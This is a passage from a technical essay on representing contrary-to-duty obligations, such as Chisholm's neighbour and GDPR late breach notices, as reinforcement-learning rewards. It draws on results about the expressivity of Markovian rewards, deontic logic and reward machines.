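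A designer who gives each norm its own penalty gets that resemblance automatically. With −10 for killing and −1 for offering a cigarette, an assassin who offers one scores −11 and an assassin who doesn't scores −10. To make offering the cigarette obligatory, the designer has to add a bonus of more than 1 for offering it before a killing, which makes the conflict between the rules visible in the reward. Separate penalties also handle a case from Prakken and Sergot, who point out that someone who has missed a neighbour's birthday party must still pay their taxes, and that existing temporal logics don't guarantee this. If the two penalties are added, missing the party doesn't change the gain from paying the taxes.

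### What the numbers add

Rewards A and B produce the same two obligations, but they can lead to different behaviour when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Smith has hired a killer who will kill Jones gently unless Smith tries to call it off. If he tries, the killer panics and murders Jones violently with probability p, and otherwise nobody dies. Doing nothing gives a reward of −10 under both A and B. Trying gives an expected reward of −15p under A, so Smith should try if p is below two thirds. Under B it gives −100p, so he should try only if p is below one tenth. If p is one half, Smith should try under A but do nothing under B.

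The ranking gives only the order of the three outcomes, so the designer has to decide how far the gentle murder lies between the other two without guidance from the norms. The numbers also introduce comparisons between whole runs. Ignoring discounting, two gentle murders are worse than one violent murder under reward A but better under reward B, and Forrester's rules imply neither result.

Ignoring risk also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by John Horty in which someone with $5 can keep it or gamble it, ending up with either $10 or nothing. The gambler wins in the best world, so if we consider only the best worlds, the person ought to gamble, however unlikely a win is. But gambling has a higher expected value than keeping the $5 only if the chance of winning is above one half.

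The Miners' Puzzle has the same structure with higher stakes. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and flood water is coming. There are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. In the best worlds, somebody blocks the right shaft. But if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) formalizes this kind of reasoning in a logic that gives each world a number for how desirable it is. An agent ought to take the action with the highest average desirability over the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart. The logic treats those worlds as equally likely, and the paper leaves other probabilities to future work.

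### Preferences without numbers

People who write a norm may not want to specify numbers. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* uses a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, which has an arrow from one feature to another when preferences about the second depend on the first. Each feature has a small table that gives its preferred value, other things being equal. The main example is an imaginary town of cat lovers that bans dogs. A house with a dog should have a fence, a house without a dog should not, and any fence should be white.

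For dogs and fences alone, these preferences produce a complete order:

1. No dog and no fence.
2. No dog but a fence.
3. A dog and a fence.
4. A dog and no fence.

Each situation differs from the next in only one feature, so one of the town's preferences applies directly to each step. Rewards of 0, −5, −10 and −15 would reproduce the order. The town's norms consist of a duty, a further duty for those who comply and the opposite further duty for those who don't. The paper proves that any set of norms with this form has a consistent CP-net, in which no outcome ranks above itself. Comparing two outcomes can be computationally hard, but with yes-or-no features and arrows that form a tree, as they do here, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

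Once colour matters as well, the order is only partial. No chain of preferences connects a house with a brown fence and no dog to a house with a white fence and a dog, so the CP-net ranks neither above the other. A reward assigns each house a number, so one must rank higher or the two must be tied.

Equal rewards can also hide the difference between an explicit permission and the absence of a rule. The town explicitly permits people to keep a cat or not, but it has no rule about bobcats. In the CP-net, having a cat and not having one are equally good, while having a bobcat and not having one are incomparable. Mary, the mayor, thinks that a resident, John, needs permission for his bobcat, and John thinks he doesn't. A reward that gives the same number with and without the animal treats cats and bobcats alike, so it cannot represent their disagreement. This loss does little harm for duties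 that follow a violation, because those duties rank the outcomes they concern.

### Deriving duties from rewards

One can also start with a reward and ask which obligations it creates. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this with *Expected Act Utilitarian deontic logic*, which they introduced in 2022. It builds on Horty's theory of what agents ought to do in branching time. An action K, taken at some moment, leaves a set of histories open, and each history has a value. The value of the action is

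Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′) × max Q(K′)

where the sum covers the moments m′ to which K may lead, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at each of them. An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. In a small example from the paper, one action is worth 7.5 and the other 7.0. Every history that the first action leaves open makes a statement B true, so the agent ought to see to it that B.

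Any Markov decision process can be unrolled into such a tree, with the discounted return as the value of each history. The optimal actions are then the same in the tree as in the decision process. The 2024 paper adds *strategic* obligations, which concern what every optimal policy guarantees if the agent follows it from then on. These obligations usually include a probability, such as a duty to have at least a 0.75 probability of avoiding a playground.

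Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate contrary-to-duty obligations with a medicine cabinet. The agent ought to ensure that the cabinet is full, and if it isn't full, the agent ought to ensure that an order goes out next. A reward can produce both duties, as in this invented example. Each day with a full cabinet earns 0 and each day without one earns −10, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent can keep a full cabinet full without losing any reward. If the cabinet is not full, placing an order reduces that day's reward by 1 and fills the cabinet by the next day with probability 0.9. Never ordering is then worth −100. Ordering every day until the medicine arrives is worth V, where V = −11 + 0.9 × 0.1 × V. This makes V about −12.1, so the agent should order.

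Suppose instead that the designer applies a penalty of 10 only once, on the step when the cabinet stops being full. The agent still has a good reason to keep it full. But once the cabinet has run out, placing an order incurs a penalty of 1 and prevents no further penalty, so the best policy is to leave it empty. An observer could not tell the two agents apart if both started with a full cabinet, because neither would ever let it run out.

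Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore force the violation. They take each next state in which the primary obligation has failed and test whether the second obligation holds from there. Their test case is a drone on a windy grid that moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. A high reward at a checkpoint creates an obligation to be there at the next step with a probability of at least 0.7. If the drone slips north towards a playground, it acquires a second obligation to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6, so that it can try again. They check this second obligation by forcing the drone north and testing the formula from there.

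The "violation" in this test may just be bad luck, since the wind can blow the drone off course even when it chooses the best action. The best next move from the northern cell is the same whether the drone got there through the wind or a bad decision. A duty to apologise, however, depends on fault, so for that duty the state would also have to show the cause.

A faulty reward can also produce faulty obligations. With the one-time penalty, for example, the logic yields a duty to leave the medicine cabinet empty. A designer can detect a faulty reward by comparing the derived obligations with norms chosen in advance, but the derived obligations are not evidence of what the agent actually ought to do.

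### Changing the policy instead of the reward

If the optimal policy doesn't satisfy an obligation, the designer can adjust the policy without changing the reward. In the main experiment by Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 in every other cell. The shortest route passes over a playground, and avoiding the playground makes the trip almost twice as long. The obligation is to avoid it with a probability of at least 0.75.

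The two main methods repeatedly adjust the probability of each action in each state. The first averages the direction that most increases the expected reward with the direction that most increases the probability of compliance. The second follows only the compliance direction while the probability of compliance is below 0.75, and only the reward direction once it is above.

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
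|---|---|---|
| Best for reward alone | Near 0 | 142 |
| Average of both directions | Near 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating directions | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method gets more reward because it takes all the risk the obligation allows. The threshold thus plays the same role as the gap between a gentle and a violent murder. Someone has to choose the threshold, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas recommend basing it on a risk analysis.

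They also tried the alternating method on 24 random 12-by-12 grids, where the agent had to discover the rewards for itself. Coins were worth 5 points, and the obligation was to avoid them with a probability above 0.75. During exploration, a *shield* kept the agent away from the coins by blocking actions that would violate the obligation. The probability of compliance rose towards the threshold but levelled off below it. When the agent learned only from reward while shielded, its policy would have complied less than 20% of the time on average without the shield. Shields have a further drawback for contrary-to-duty obligations, because an agent that never reaches a violating state gets no practice in what to do there.

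Checking obligations is feasible for much larger models. On a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each obligation the paper reports took 20 to 25 seconds to check.

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a more systematic algorithm for modifying a policy. It starts from a policy that satisfies the constraint and goes through the states one by one. In each state it considers only the actions that keep the probability of compliance high enough, and it switches to the most valuable of these if that raises the expected return. The paper proves that the algorithm ends with a compliant policy that no change of action in a single state can improve. A policy that differs in several states at once may still be better. The algorithm found the best compliant policy on a four-state example, but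 it stopped at a worse one on a six-state grid. Occasional random choices helped. When the robot on that grid had to avoid a hazard until it reached a goal, the best setting led to the best policy in 42 of 100 runs.

The algorithm does not enforce contrary-to-duty obligations, because it allows every action in a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the constraint. A robot that has already entered the hazard just pursues its mission, and the constraint does not require it to leave quickly or warn anyone. Those duties would need separate constraints or rewards.

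The paper also distinguishes the explicit reward for the mission from an implicit "deontic" reward, under which satisfying the obligation would be optimal. The algorithm never constructs this second reward, which may not always exist in Markovian form. Earlier results show that Markovian rewards cannot capture some requirements in linear temporal logic, and the paper suggests the same is probably true of the probabilistic logic it uses.

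### The best action in a bad state

The medicine cabinet brings out an advantage of Markovian rewards. An optimal policy, in the strict sense of one that does best from every state, already includes a response to every violation that the state shows. Its values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The equation applies to the empty cabinet just as it does to the full one, regardless of how the cabinet became empty. A designer doesn't need a separate mechanism to detect the violation and switch the agent to a second set of rules. The rewards still have to rank the responses correctly, which the one-time penalty for the cabinet did not do.

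The state, or the action at the same step, must also show the violation. Forrester's murder meets this condition because the action itself is the violation. The fence, the empty cabinet and the short gap between two cars meet it because they are still present in the state.

One of the drone experiments shows what happens when a relevant fact is missing from the state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas let the drone fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where inspectors examine its cargo. The best policy that visited the checkpoint had an expected reward below 40, compared with almost 120 for avoiding the playground. The drone's location doesn't show whether the inspection has happened, so a memoryless policy has to make the same choice in each cell before and after it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that going to the checkpoint would be better if the policy could change after the visit and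 send the drone along the faster northern route.

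## Chisholm's neighbour as a two-step decision: what a state-based reward cannot rank

The drone's state left out whether an inspection had taken place. A similar gap in Chisholm's story is simple enough to allow a complete proof. At noon the man either goes or stays. At one o'clock he is at a telephone, where he either tells his neighbours he is coming or keeps silent, and then the run ends. Suppose the state at one o'clock doesn't include whether he went. In a longer story this omission would be a flaw, because we couldn't use the state to predict where he would be at two o'clock. Here the run ends before then, so no such prediction is needed.

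A Markovian reward gives one number to each choice at noon, r₀(go) and r₀(stay), and one to each choice at the telephone, r₁(tell) and r₁(silent). The return of a run is

G = r₀(first choice) + γ · r₁(second choice)

After going, the man ought to tell, so telling must have the higher return:

r₀(go) + γ · r₁(tell) > r₀(go) + γ · r₁(silent)

After staying, he ought to keep silent:

r₀(stay) + γ · r₁(silent) > r₀(stay) + γ · r₁(tell)

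The reward for the first choice appears on both sides of each inequality, so it cancels. If γ is above 0, the first inequality requires r₁(tell) to be greater than r₁(silent), and the second requires the opposite. If γ is 0, the call has no effect on the return and both inequalities fail. So no Markovian reward over these states ranks the runs in the order Chisholm's sentences require.

A harsher penalty for staying doesn't help, because r₀ has already cancelled. Making the reward also depend on the next state doesn't help either. In a Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so if the current state doesn't show whether the man took the bus, the next state can't either.

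### A reward that seems to work

A Markovian reward can still make it optimal to go and tell. Let the reward be −10 for staying and −2 for silence, with no other rewards and γ = 1. The second column of the table gives the returns.

| Run | Bus not recorded | Bus recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and tells | 0 | 0 |
| Goes and keeps silent | −2 | −2 |
| Stays and keeps silent | −12 | −10 |
| Stays and tells | −10 | −13 |

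The run with the highest total reward is the right one, but a man who has stayed at home now gains 2 by announcing a visit he won't make. Any advantage the reward gives to telling applies equally whether he went or stayed.

Requiring the policy to do best from every state exposed the faulty library reward, but it doesn't help here. The late borrower was in a separate state, whereas the man on the bus and the man at home are in the same state, where telling is the best action.

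Making one chosen behaviour optimal is generally easy. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that any deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal under some Markovian reward. They instead require a reward to rank all policies faithfully, because a learning algorithm often can't find the best policy in a complex environment.

### Recording the missed bus

Adding whether the man went to the state fixes this. The telephone state then becomes two states, which can have different rewards. If the penalties are 10 for staying, 2 for silence after going, and 3 for telling after staying, then with γ = 1 the four returns are 0, −2, −10 and −13, as in the last column of the table. With γ = 0.9 they are 0, −1.8, −10 and −12.7, in the same order.

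This reward is Markovian over the larger set of states. It makes silence the better choice for the man at home, and his return of −10 still includes a penalty for his absence.

Chisholm's sentences do not determine every number in the column, because they don't settle whether it is worse to arrive unannounced or to stay at home and keep quiet. If the penalty for staying were 1 instead of 10, the man who stays and keeps quiet would score −1 and the unannounced visitor −2, and all the duties in the story would still hold. The designer has to make that comparison on other grounds.

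Another possible repair is to merge the two decisions. If the man chose one of four complete plans at noon, each plan could have its own reward, as Smith's three actions did in Forrester's puzzle. But if he plans to go and tell, and then finds that the bus has broken down, he has to decide again at one o'clock, and he can decide correctly only if he knows that he didn't go.

### Three kinds of task

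The main counterexample in the 2021 paper by Abel and colleagues has the same structure as the telephone call, although the paper is about reward in general, not obligations. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. The task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of runs. Either kind of ordering may leave some pairs unranked.

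The paper uses two criteria for a set of acceptable policies. The *equal* criterion requires every acceptable policy to have the same, optimal value from the start state. The *range* criterion allows their values to differ, as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy.

Theorem 4.1 states that, for each of the three kinds of task, some environments have a task that no Markovian reward can realise. Not every environment has such a task. Forrester's puzzle has a single decision and a separate reward for each action, so the rewards can produce any ranking of the actions.

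One example proves the theorem for all three kinds. It has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes each action in exactly one state, much as the logical function XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal, because in a Markovian problem the best action in one state can't depend on which optimal action the agent takes in the other. If we call both going and keeping silent action 1, and both staying and telling action 2, the acceptable policies are "go and tell" and "stay and keep silent".

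Chisholm would not call staying at home acceptable, even in silence, so his story is closer to an ordering than to a set of acceptable policies. A Markovian reward can express either of two weaker versions of that ordering, but not both. It can make "go and tell" the best policy, as above. It can instead make "stay and tell" the worst, for example by giving a reward of −1 for staying and −1 for telling. The returns are then 0 for going silently, −1 for going and telling, −1 for staying silently and −2 for staying and telling. The two versions conflict because the first requires a higher reward for telling than for silence at the telephone, and the second requires the reverse.

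The second of these rewards also shows how the equal and range criteria differ. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to stay and tell. The reward meets the range criterion, because each of the three acceptable policies has a higher value than the unacceptable one. The task is impossible under the equal criterion, because if the three acceptable policies had equal values, going would have the same value as staying, and telling would have the same value as not telling. The unacceptable policy would then have the same value as the other three.

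The same problem arises in tasks that have nothing to do with morality. Another of the paper's examples is the instruction to always move in the same direction, whichever it is, in a grid where the state is only the agent's position. In a blog post on the paper, Abel and colleagues use the task of circling a grid, clockwise or anticlockwise. A clockwise step is right only if the agent was already moving clockwise, and its position doesn't show that. Letting the designer choose the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't always help. The paper proves that the XOR task remains inexpressible in either case.

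### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. For each state s and action a, the weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take that action there:

ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

where the sum runs over the time steps t. The value of the policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions. The environment and the policy fix the weights, and only the rewards are unknown. A demand that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and a standard method called linear programming can solve a whole list of such inequalities at once. To exclude ties, the algorithm requires each difference to be at least ε and makes ε as large as possible.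 If the largest ε is above 0, it returns the rewards. Otherwise no suitable reward exists.

For the telephone call without the record, the two demands become

γ · [r₁(tell) − r₁(silent)] ≥ ε

γ · [r₁(silent) − r₁(tell)] ≥ ε

Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive and the algorithm reports failure. If the state includes the bus, the two demands involve different rewards, so they do not conflict.

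The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so comparing every unacceptable policy with every acceptable one would often be impractical. The paper shows that it is enough to check the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This works because a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, can turn any policy into an optimal one. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe before it reaches an acceptable one, so if every fringe policy is worse than every acceptable policy, all the other unacceptable policies are too.

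The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem, but only if rewards can take infinitely many values. The paper proves that realising an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard if the designer has to choose rewards from a fixed, finite list, so an efficient general method is unlikely in that case.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues propose using these algorithms to find out when a state description is insufficient for a task. For contrary-to-duty obligations, a designer can write down the required ranking, run the test, and add a violation record if the test fails. A failure doesn't identify the missing fact, though, and the designer must already have a ranking that distinguishes the man who went from the man who stayed.

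The designer also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues construct two environments with the same two states and two actions. In the first, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. The second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. The task is to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, which keeps the agent in the first state in one environment and in the second state in the other. A reward that depends only on the state can realise the task in either environment alone but not in both, because it would have to favour a different state in each. Rewarding the prescribed actions, however, would work in both. A designer who is unsure of the environment may therefore do better to reward the required act than its usual result.

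### How many tasks are inexpressible

To find out whether inexpressible tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and ran the test on each. Each data point covered 200 sets. The environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transitions, except when they were varying one of these features. Three actions in each of four states give 81 deterministic policies.

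Nearly every condition had some inexpressible sets, and clearly more sets were expressible under the range criterion than under the equal criterion. The share of expressible sets fell as the number of acceptable policies rose and as those policies became more different from each other. The paper calls the second trend the most striking, but warns that such trends may depend on the environments chosen.

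These shares show that the XOR task is not an isolated case, but they don't measure how often real contrary-to-duty obligations are inexpressible, because random sets of policies are not norms. The trend with difference between policies also fits the telephone call, where the two runs with an appropriate call, "go and tell" and "stay and keep silent", have no action in common.

### States an obedient agent never reaches

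Markovian rewards fail for a different reason in the paper's other counterexample. Its environment has two states, and one action in the start state keeps the agent there forever. The only acceptable policy takes this action and would take action 1 in the other state. A rival policy differs only in that it would take action 2 in the other state. Neither policy ever reaches that state, so both have the same value from the start state under every reward.

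The same thing happens in Chisholm's story after the repair. Suppose two men always go and tell, but if they stayed at home, the first would keep silent and the second would call. With a perfectly reliable bus, both have a value of 0 at noon. The reward penalises the call from home by 3, but that penalty never enters either man's value. We therefore cannot tell from start-state values how an agent that never violates its primary obligation would respond to a violation.

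This would be harmless if agents never made mistakes and nothing unexpected happened. Suppose instead that the bus breaks down with probability p, and that being left at home carries a penalty of 10 whatever the cause. With γ = 1, the policy of then keeping silent has a value of −10p, and the policy of calling has a value of −13p. If p is one in ten, the values are −1 and −1.3. If p is one in ten thousand, they differ by only 0.0003, and an agent that learns by trial and error is stranded about once in ten thousand attempts. The reward is correct in both cases, but in the second the agent gets very little experience of the contrary-to-duty obligation.

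A designer can force the violation instead, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did when they pushed their drone off course. If one run in a hundred starts with the man already at home and the bus gone, calling from home lowers the average value by 0.03, however reliable the bus is. Abel and colleagues note that averaging over several starting points adds nothing new in principle, because an artificial first state can always be added that leads to each of them with the desired probability. They also consider requiring good policies to beat bad ones from every state, but many inexpressible tasks, including the XOR task, remain inexpressible under that requirement.

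Evaluation, like start-state value, can miss bad behaviour in states the agent rarely enters. In a further experiment, an agent was trained on the paper's small grid with the goal and the fire. The agent slips with probability 0.35 and moves at right angles to its intended direction. Under the two acceptable policies, which are very cautious, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe sideways action and waits for a slip to carry it forward. With a reward designed by the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly further away from them. But the measure of success compared policies only in the states along the learned policy's own path, so an agent could get a perfect score and still behave badly in a state it rarely entered, such as the one that follows a violation.

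### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, known as the *reward hypothesis*. It holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replaces the question of whether this is true with five conditions, which it calls axioms, on preferences between histories or lotteries over histories:

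- *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
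- *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two options multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ, which may depend on the step but must lie between 0 and 1.

The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility u for every history, which is enough for a history-based reward, because the reward for a step can be the change it makes to the utility of the history so far. With the numbers above, the man's utility is −10 after staying and −13 after staying and telling, so telling earns −3 if he stayed. The paper proves that a Markovian reward can represent a preference exactly when the preference also meets the fifth condition.

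Chisholm's preferences violate the fifth condition. If t is the step before the call, the condition requires

u(t, then tell) − u(t, then silent) = γ(t) × [u(tell) − u(silent)]

The left side is 2 if t is going and −3 if t is staying. The bracket on the right is the same in both cases, so it cannot be positive for going and negative for staying, as these values require. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken or remove a preference but cannot reverse it. With a factor of 0 after staying, the man at home would have no reason to prefer either silence or telling.

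*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* applies the same analysis to the two counterexamples from 2021. The XOR task violates temporal γ-indifference. The task with the unreachable state conflicts with an earlier assumption, that preferences between policies depend only on the histories they produce. Under that assumption, two policies that produce the same histories must be ranked equally.

This assumption seems a good way to deal with the unreachable state for contrary-to-duty obligations. It keeps the preference for silence after staying as a preference between two histories that begin with staying, even if no policy under discussion produces either. That preference affects the comparison of policies as soon as the environment includes a chance of breakdown. Even under this assumption, though, an agent that always catches the bus does not show how it would behave without one.

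Risk aversion can create the same structure as Chisholm's story. In an example from the paper, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best choice is the opposite of what the agent received first. Adding the earlier outcome to the state again solves the problem.

The paper also allows the designer to observe more than the agent does. Alice might see whether the man caught the bus and reward his call correctly, even if his own state doesn't include that fact. He still couldn't follow the norm, because he couldn't make his call depend on whether he caught the bus. If the bus breaks down with probability p, and he always tries to go and always makes the same choice at the telephone, telling gives him an expected reward of −13p and silence gives him −2(1 − p) − 10p.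 Telling is better if p is below 0.4, so he would then call even when a breakdown had kept him at home. An agent needs access to the violation record to comply with a duty that depends on it.

### Is it irrational to care about the past?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a condition called *memorylessness*, under which the path that led to a state never affects which future is better from there. To motivate it, they describe an agent that reaches a third state through either of two others, then chooses between two final states. Without the condition, the agent's preferred final state might depend on its route, as it does for the man at the telephone. They find it reasonable to exclude such preferences because, if the present state contains everything relevant for predicting the future, it should also contain everything needed to compare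 futures.

Contrary-to-duty obligations are a strong reason to doubt that inference. The library's state was enough to predict where the books would be, but not to determine who owed a fine. If rationality required memorylessness over such a state, it would be irrational to think that the late borrower should pay and the punctual one should not. Memorylessness is more plausible as a rule for building models, under which a state must include whatever affects how the future is evaluated as well as whatever affects the future itself. Under this rule, a violation record belongs in the state for the same reason as the position of the bus.

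More complicated kinds of reward still need the state to record whether the man went. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow each step to multiply the value of everything after it by any positive number, including numbers above 1. Staying could then make the call matter more or less, but a positive multiplier doesn't change which call is better. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity and obtains rewards that are lists of numbers in order of priority. These can represent an outcome so bad that no gain elsewhere makes up for any chance of it. But the framework keeps memorylessness, so if the state doesn't show whether the man went, the two calls are ranked the same way in both cases.

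Researchers disagree about how far the five conditions settle the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as "axiomatically settled". Abel and Ho regard the conditions as one possible choice and suspect there are many others, although Abel co-authored the theorem. The disagreement matters little for Chisholm's story, because the two inequalities at the telephone contradict each other even if we assume none of the conditions.

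Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the orderings of policies that each can express. They find that reward machines and linear temporal logic can each express tasks that the other cannot, and they argue that no method is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state of the original environment. An agent can do more if it also sees the state of an automaton that monitors the run. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) proves that a memoryless policy over this combined state can achieve the best result for the history-based objectives that the automaton encodes.

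## The late data-breach notice: deadlines and reward machines

Chisholm's neighbour only has to remember whether he took the bus, but an agent with a deadline must also track time. Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a deadline and imposes a further duty on those who miss it. A *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. A notice sent after 72 hours must include reasons for the delay. Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt.

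A data breach need not violate any norm. The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* paraphrases the GDPR's definition as any breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A thief can get past a controller's security even if it was adequate. The duty to notify within 72 hours is therefore an ordinary conditional obligation, like the duty to stop for waiting pedestrians. It is the primary obligation here, and the duty to give reasons for a late notice is the contrary-to-duty obligation.

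The words "where feasible" excuse some late notices. If a flood cuts a controller off from its offices for four days, notice within 72 hours may not be feasible, and the controller violates nothing by being late. It must still give reasons, as it must for a violation, and these help the authority tell the two apart. A controller that has its notice ready after three hours but sends it after 70 may have delayed unduly, even though it met the 72-hour deadline. The model below ignores both cases and treats a notice as compliant up to hour 72 and as a violation after that.

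The time limit may change. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would extend it to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk breaches (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They also want 96 hours, and would require a notice only if the breach is likely to create a high risk (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and the limit in force was still 72 hours in November (Diario Sabemos, *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), which Cornelißen expects in February 2027. An earlier Council draft, from May, keeps the duty to give reasons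 for a late notice (Council of the EU, 2026). Under that draft, the amendments would change when the duties to notify and to give reasons apply, but not how they are related.

### Punctual, maintenance and achievement obligations

*Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes two kinds of obligation with deadlines. An *achievement obligation* requires something to happen at least once before the deadline, such as payment within 30 days of an invoice. A *maintenance obligation* requires something to hold at every moment up to the deadline. For example, a bank may require new customers to keep a positive balance for their first 30 days.

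*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler) also uses *punctual obligations*, which have no deadline and must be met at the moment their condition holds. The paper gives a temporal-logic formula for the violation of each type of obligation. In the table, β is the condition that triggers the obligation, α is what it requires, and δ is the deadline.

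| Obligation | Violation formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual | eventually (β and not α) | A late notice must include reasons |
| Maintenance | eventually (β and (not δ until not α)) | A new customer's balance must stay positive |
| Achievement | eventually (β and (not α until δ)) | A controller must notify the authority in time |

The last formula is true of a run in which the controller learns of a data breach and the deadline then arrives with no notice before it. If the notice goes out at hour 48, "not α until δ" is false because α holds before δ occurs. The maintenance formula reverses the roles, so it is true when the requirement fails at some point and the deadline has not passed before then.

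"Until" does not constrain α at the moment δ occurs, so an action at that moment comes too late. A notice at hour 72 is still in time under Article 33, so δ must stand for the start of hour 73. Governatori and colleagues make the same adjustment for the invoice, where their rule detects a violation 31 days after receipt.

Some duties continue after a missed deadline. A customer who has not paid after 30 days still has to pay. But a baker who has not delivered a wedding cake by the time of the wedding no longer has to deliver it, because the guests have no use for it afterwards. Governatori and colleagues represent this difference by the interval over which each obligation holds. The duty to pay starts when the invoice arrives and has no fixed end, but a separate rule ends it on payment. The duty to deliver the cake lasts only until the wedding. A maintenance obligation always ends at its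 deadline.

Their classification varies four features: obligation or permission, achievement or maintenance, whether there is an explicit sanction, and whether the duty persists. Nine of the 16 combinations make sense. Article 33's primary obligation resembles an invoice with a fine for late payment, since both are achievement obligations that persist and trigger another obligation when violated. The resemblance is imperfect because a sanction in their sense must be something the offender strongly dislikes, and few offenders would strongly dislike writing a paragraph of explanation. They also point out that legislators may need to set a further deadline for the fine, and so on, creating a "cascade" of obligations.

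The achievement formula does not show whether a duty persists. It becomes true when the deadline passes and stays true whatever happens later, so it is true both of a controller that notifies at hour 94 and of one that never notifies. A penalty attached to this formula alone would be the same for both, like the library's blanket penalty for late books.

### A reward machine for Article 33

A *reward machine* is a finite automaton that pays rewards. In the version that Toro Icarte and colleagues call simple, it has a finite set of states, one of which is the initial state, and two functions. One gives the next machine state u′ from the current state u and the events of the current step, and the other gives the reward from the same two things:

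u′ = δᵤ(u, events)

r = δᵣ(u, events)

The machine for Article 33 needs three states. In *Clear*, the controller has no unreported data breach. In *Running*, it knows of one and still has time to report it. In *Overdue*, the 72 hours have passed without a notice. Each step lasts an hour, and the penalties are invented.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The controller becomes aware of a data breach | Running | 0 |
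| Running | Notice, with or without reasons | Clear | 0 |
| Running | Hour 73 begins without an earlier notice | Overdue | −10 |
| Overdue | An hour passes without a notice | Overdue | −0.1 |
| Overdue | Notice with reasons | Clear | 0 |
| Overdue | Notice without reasons | Clear | −5 |

If nothing relevant happens in Clear or Running, the machine stays in that state and gives a reward of 0. The Overdue state records the violation. The machine enters it when the controller violates the primary obligation and leaves it when the notice arrives.

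Suppose the controller learns of a data breach at hour 0. In one run it notifies the authority at hour 48, and the machine goes from Clear to Running and back without a penalty. In the other two runs it notifies at hour 94. The machine then pays −10 at hour 73 and −0.1 at each of the 20 hours from 74 to 93. At hour 94 it pays 0 if the notice includes reasons and −5 if not. With reasons, the return is

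G = −10γ⁷³ − 0.1 × (γ⁷⁴ + γ⁷⁵ + … + γ⁹³)

and without reasons it is lower by 5γ⁹⁴.

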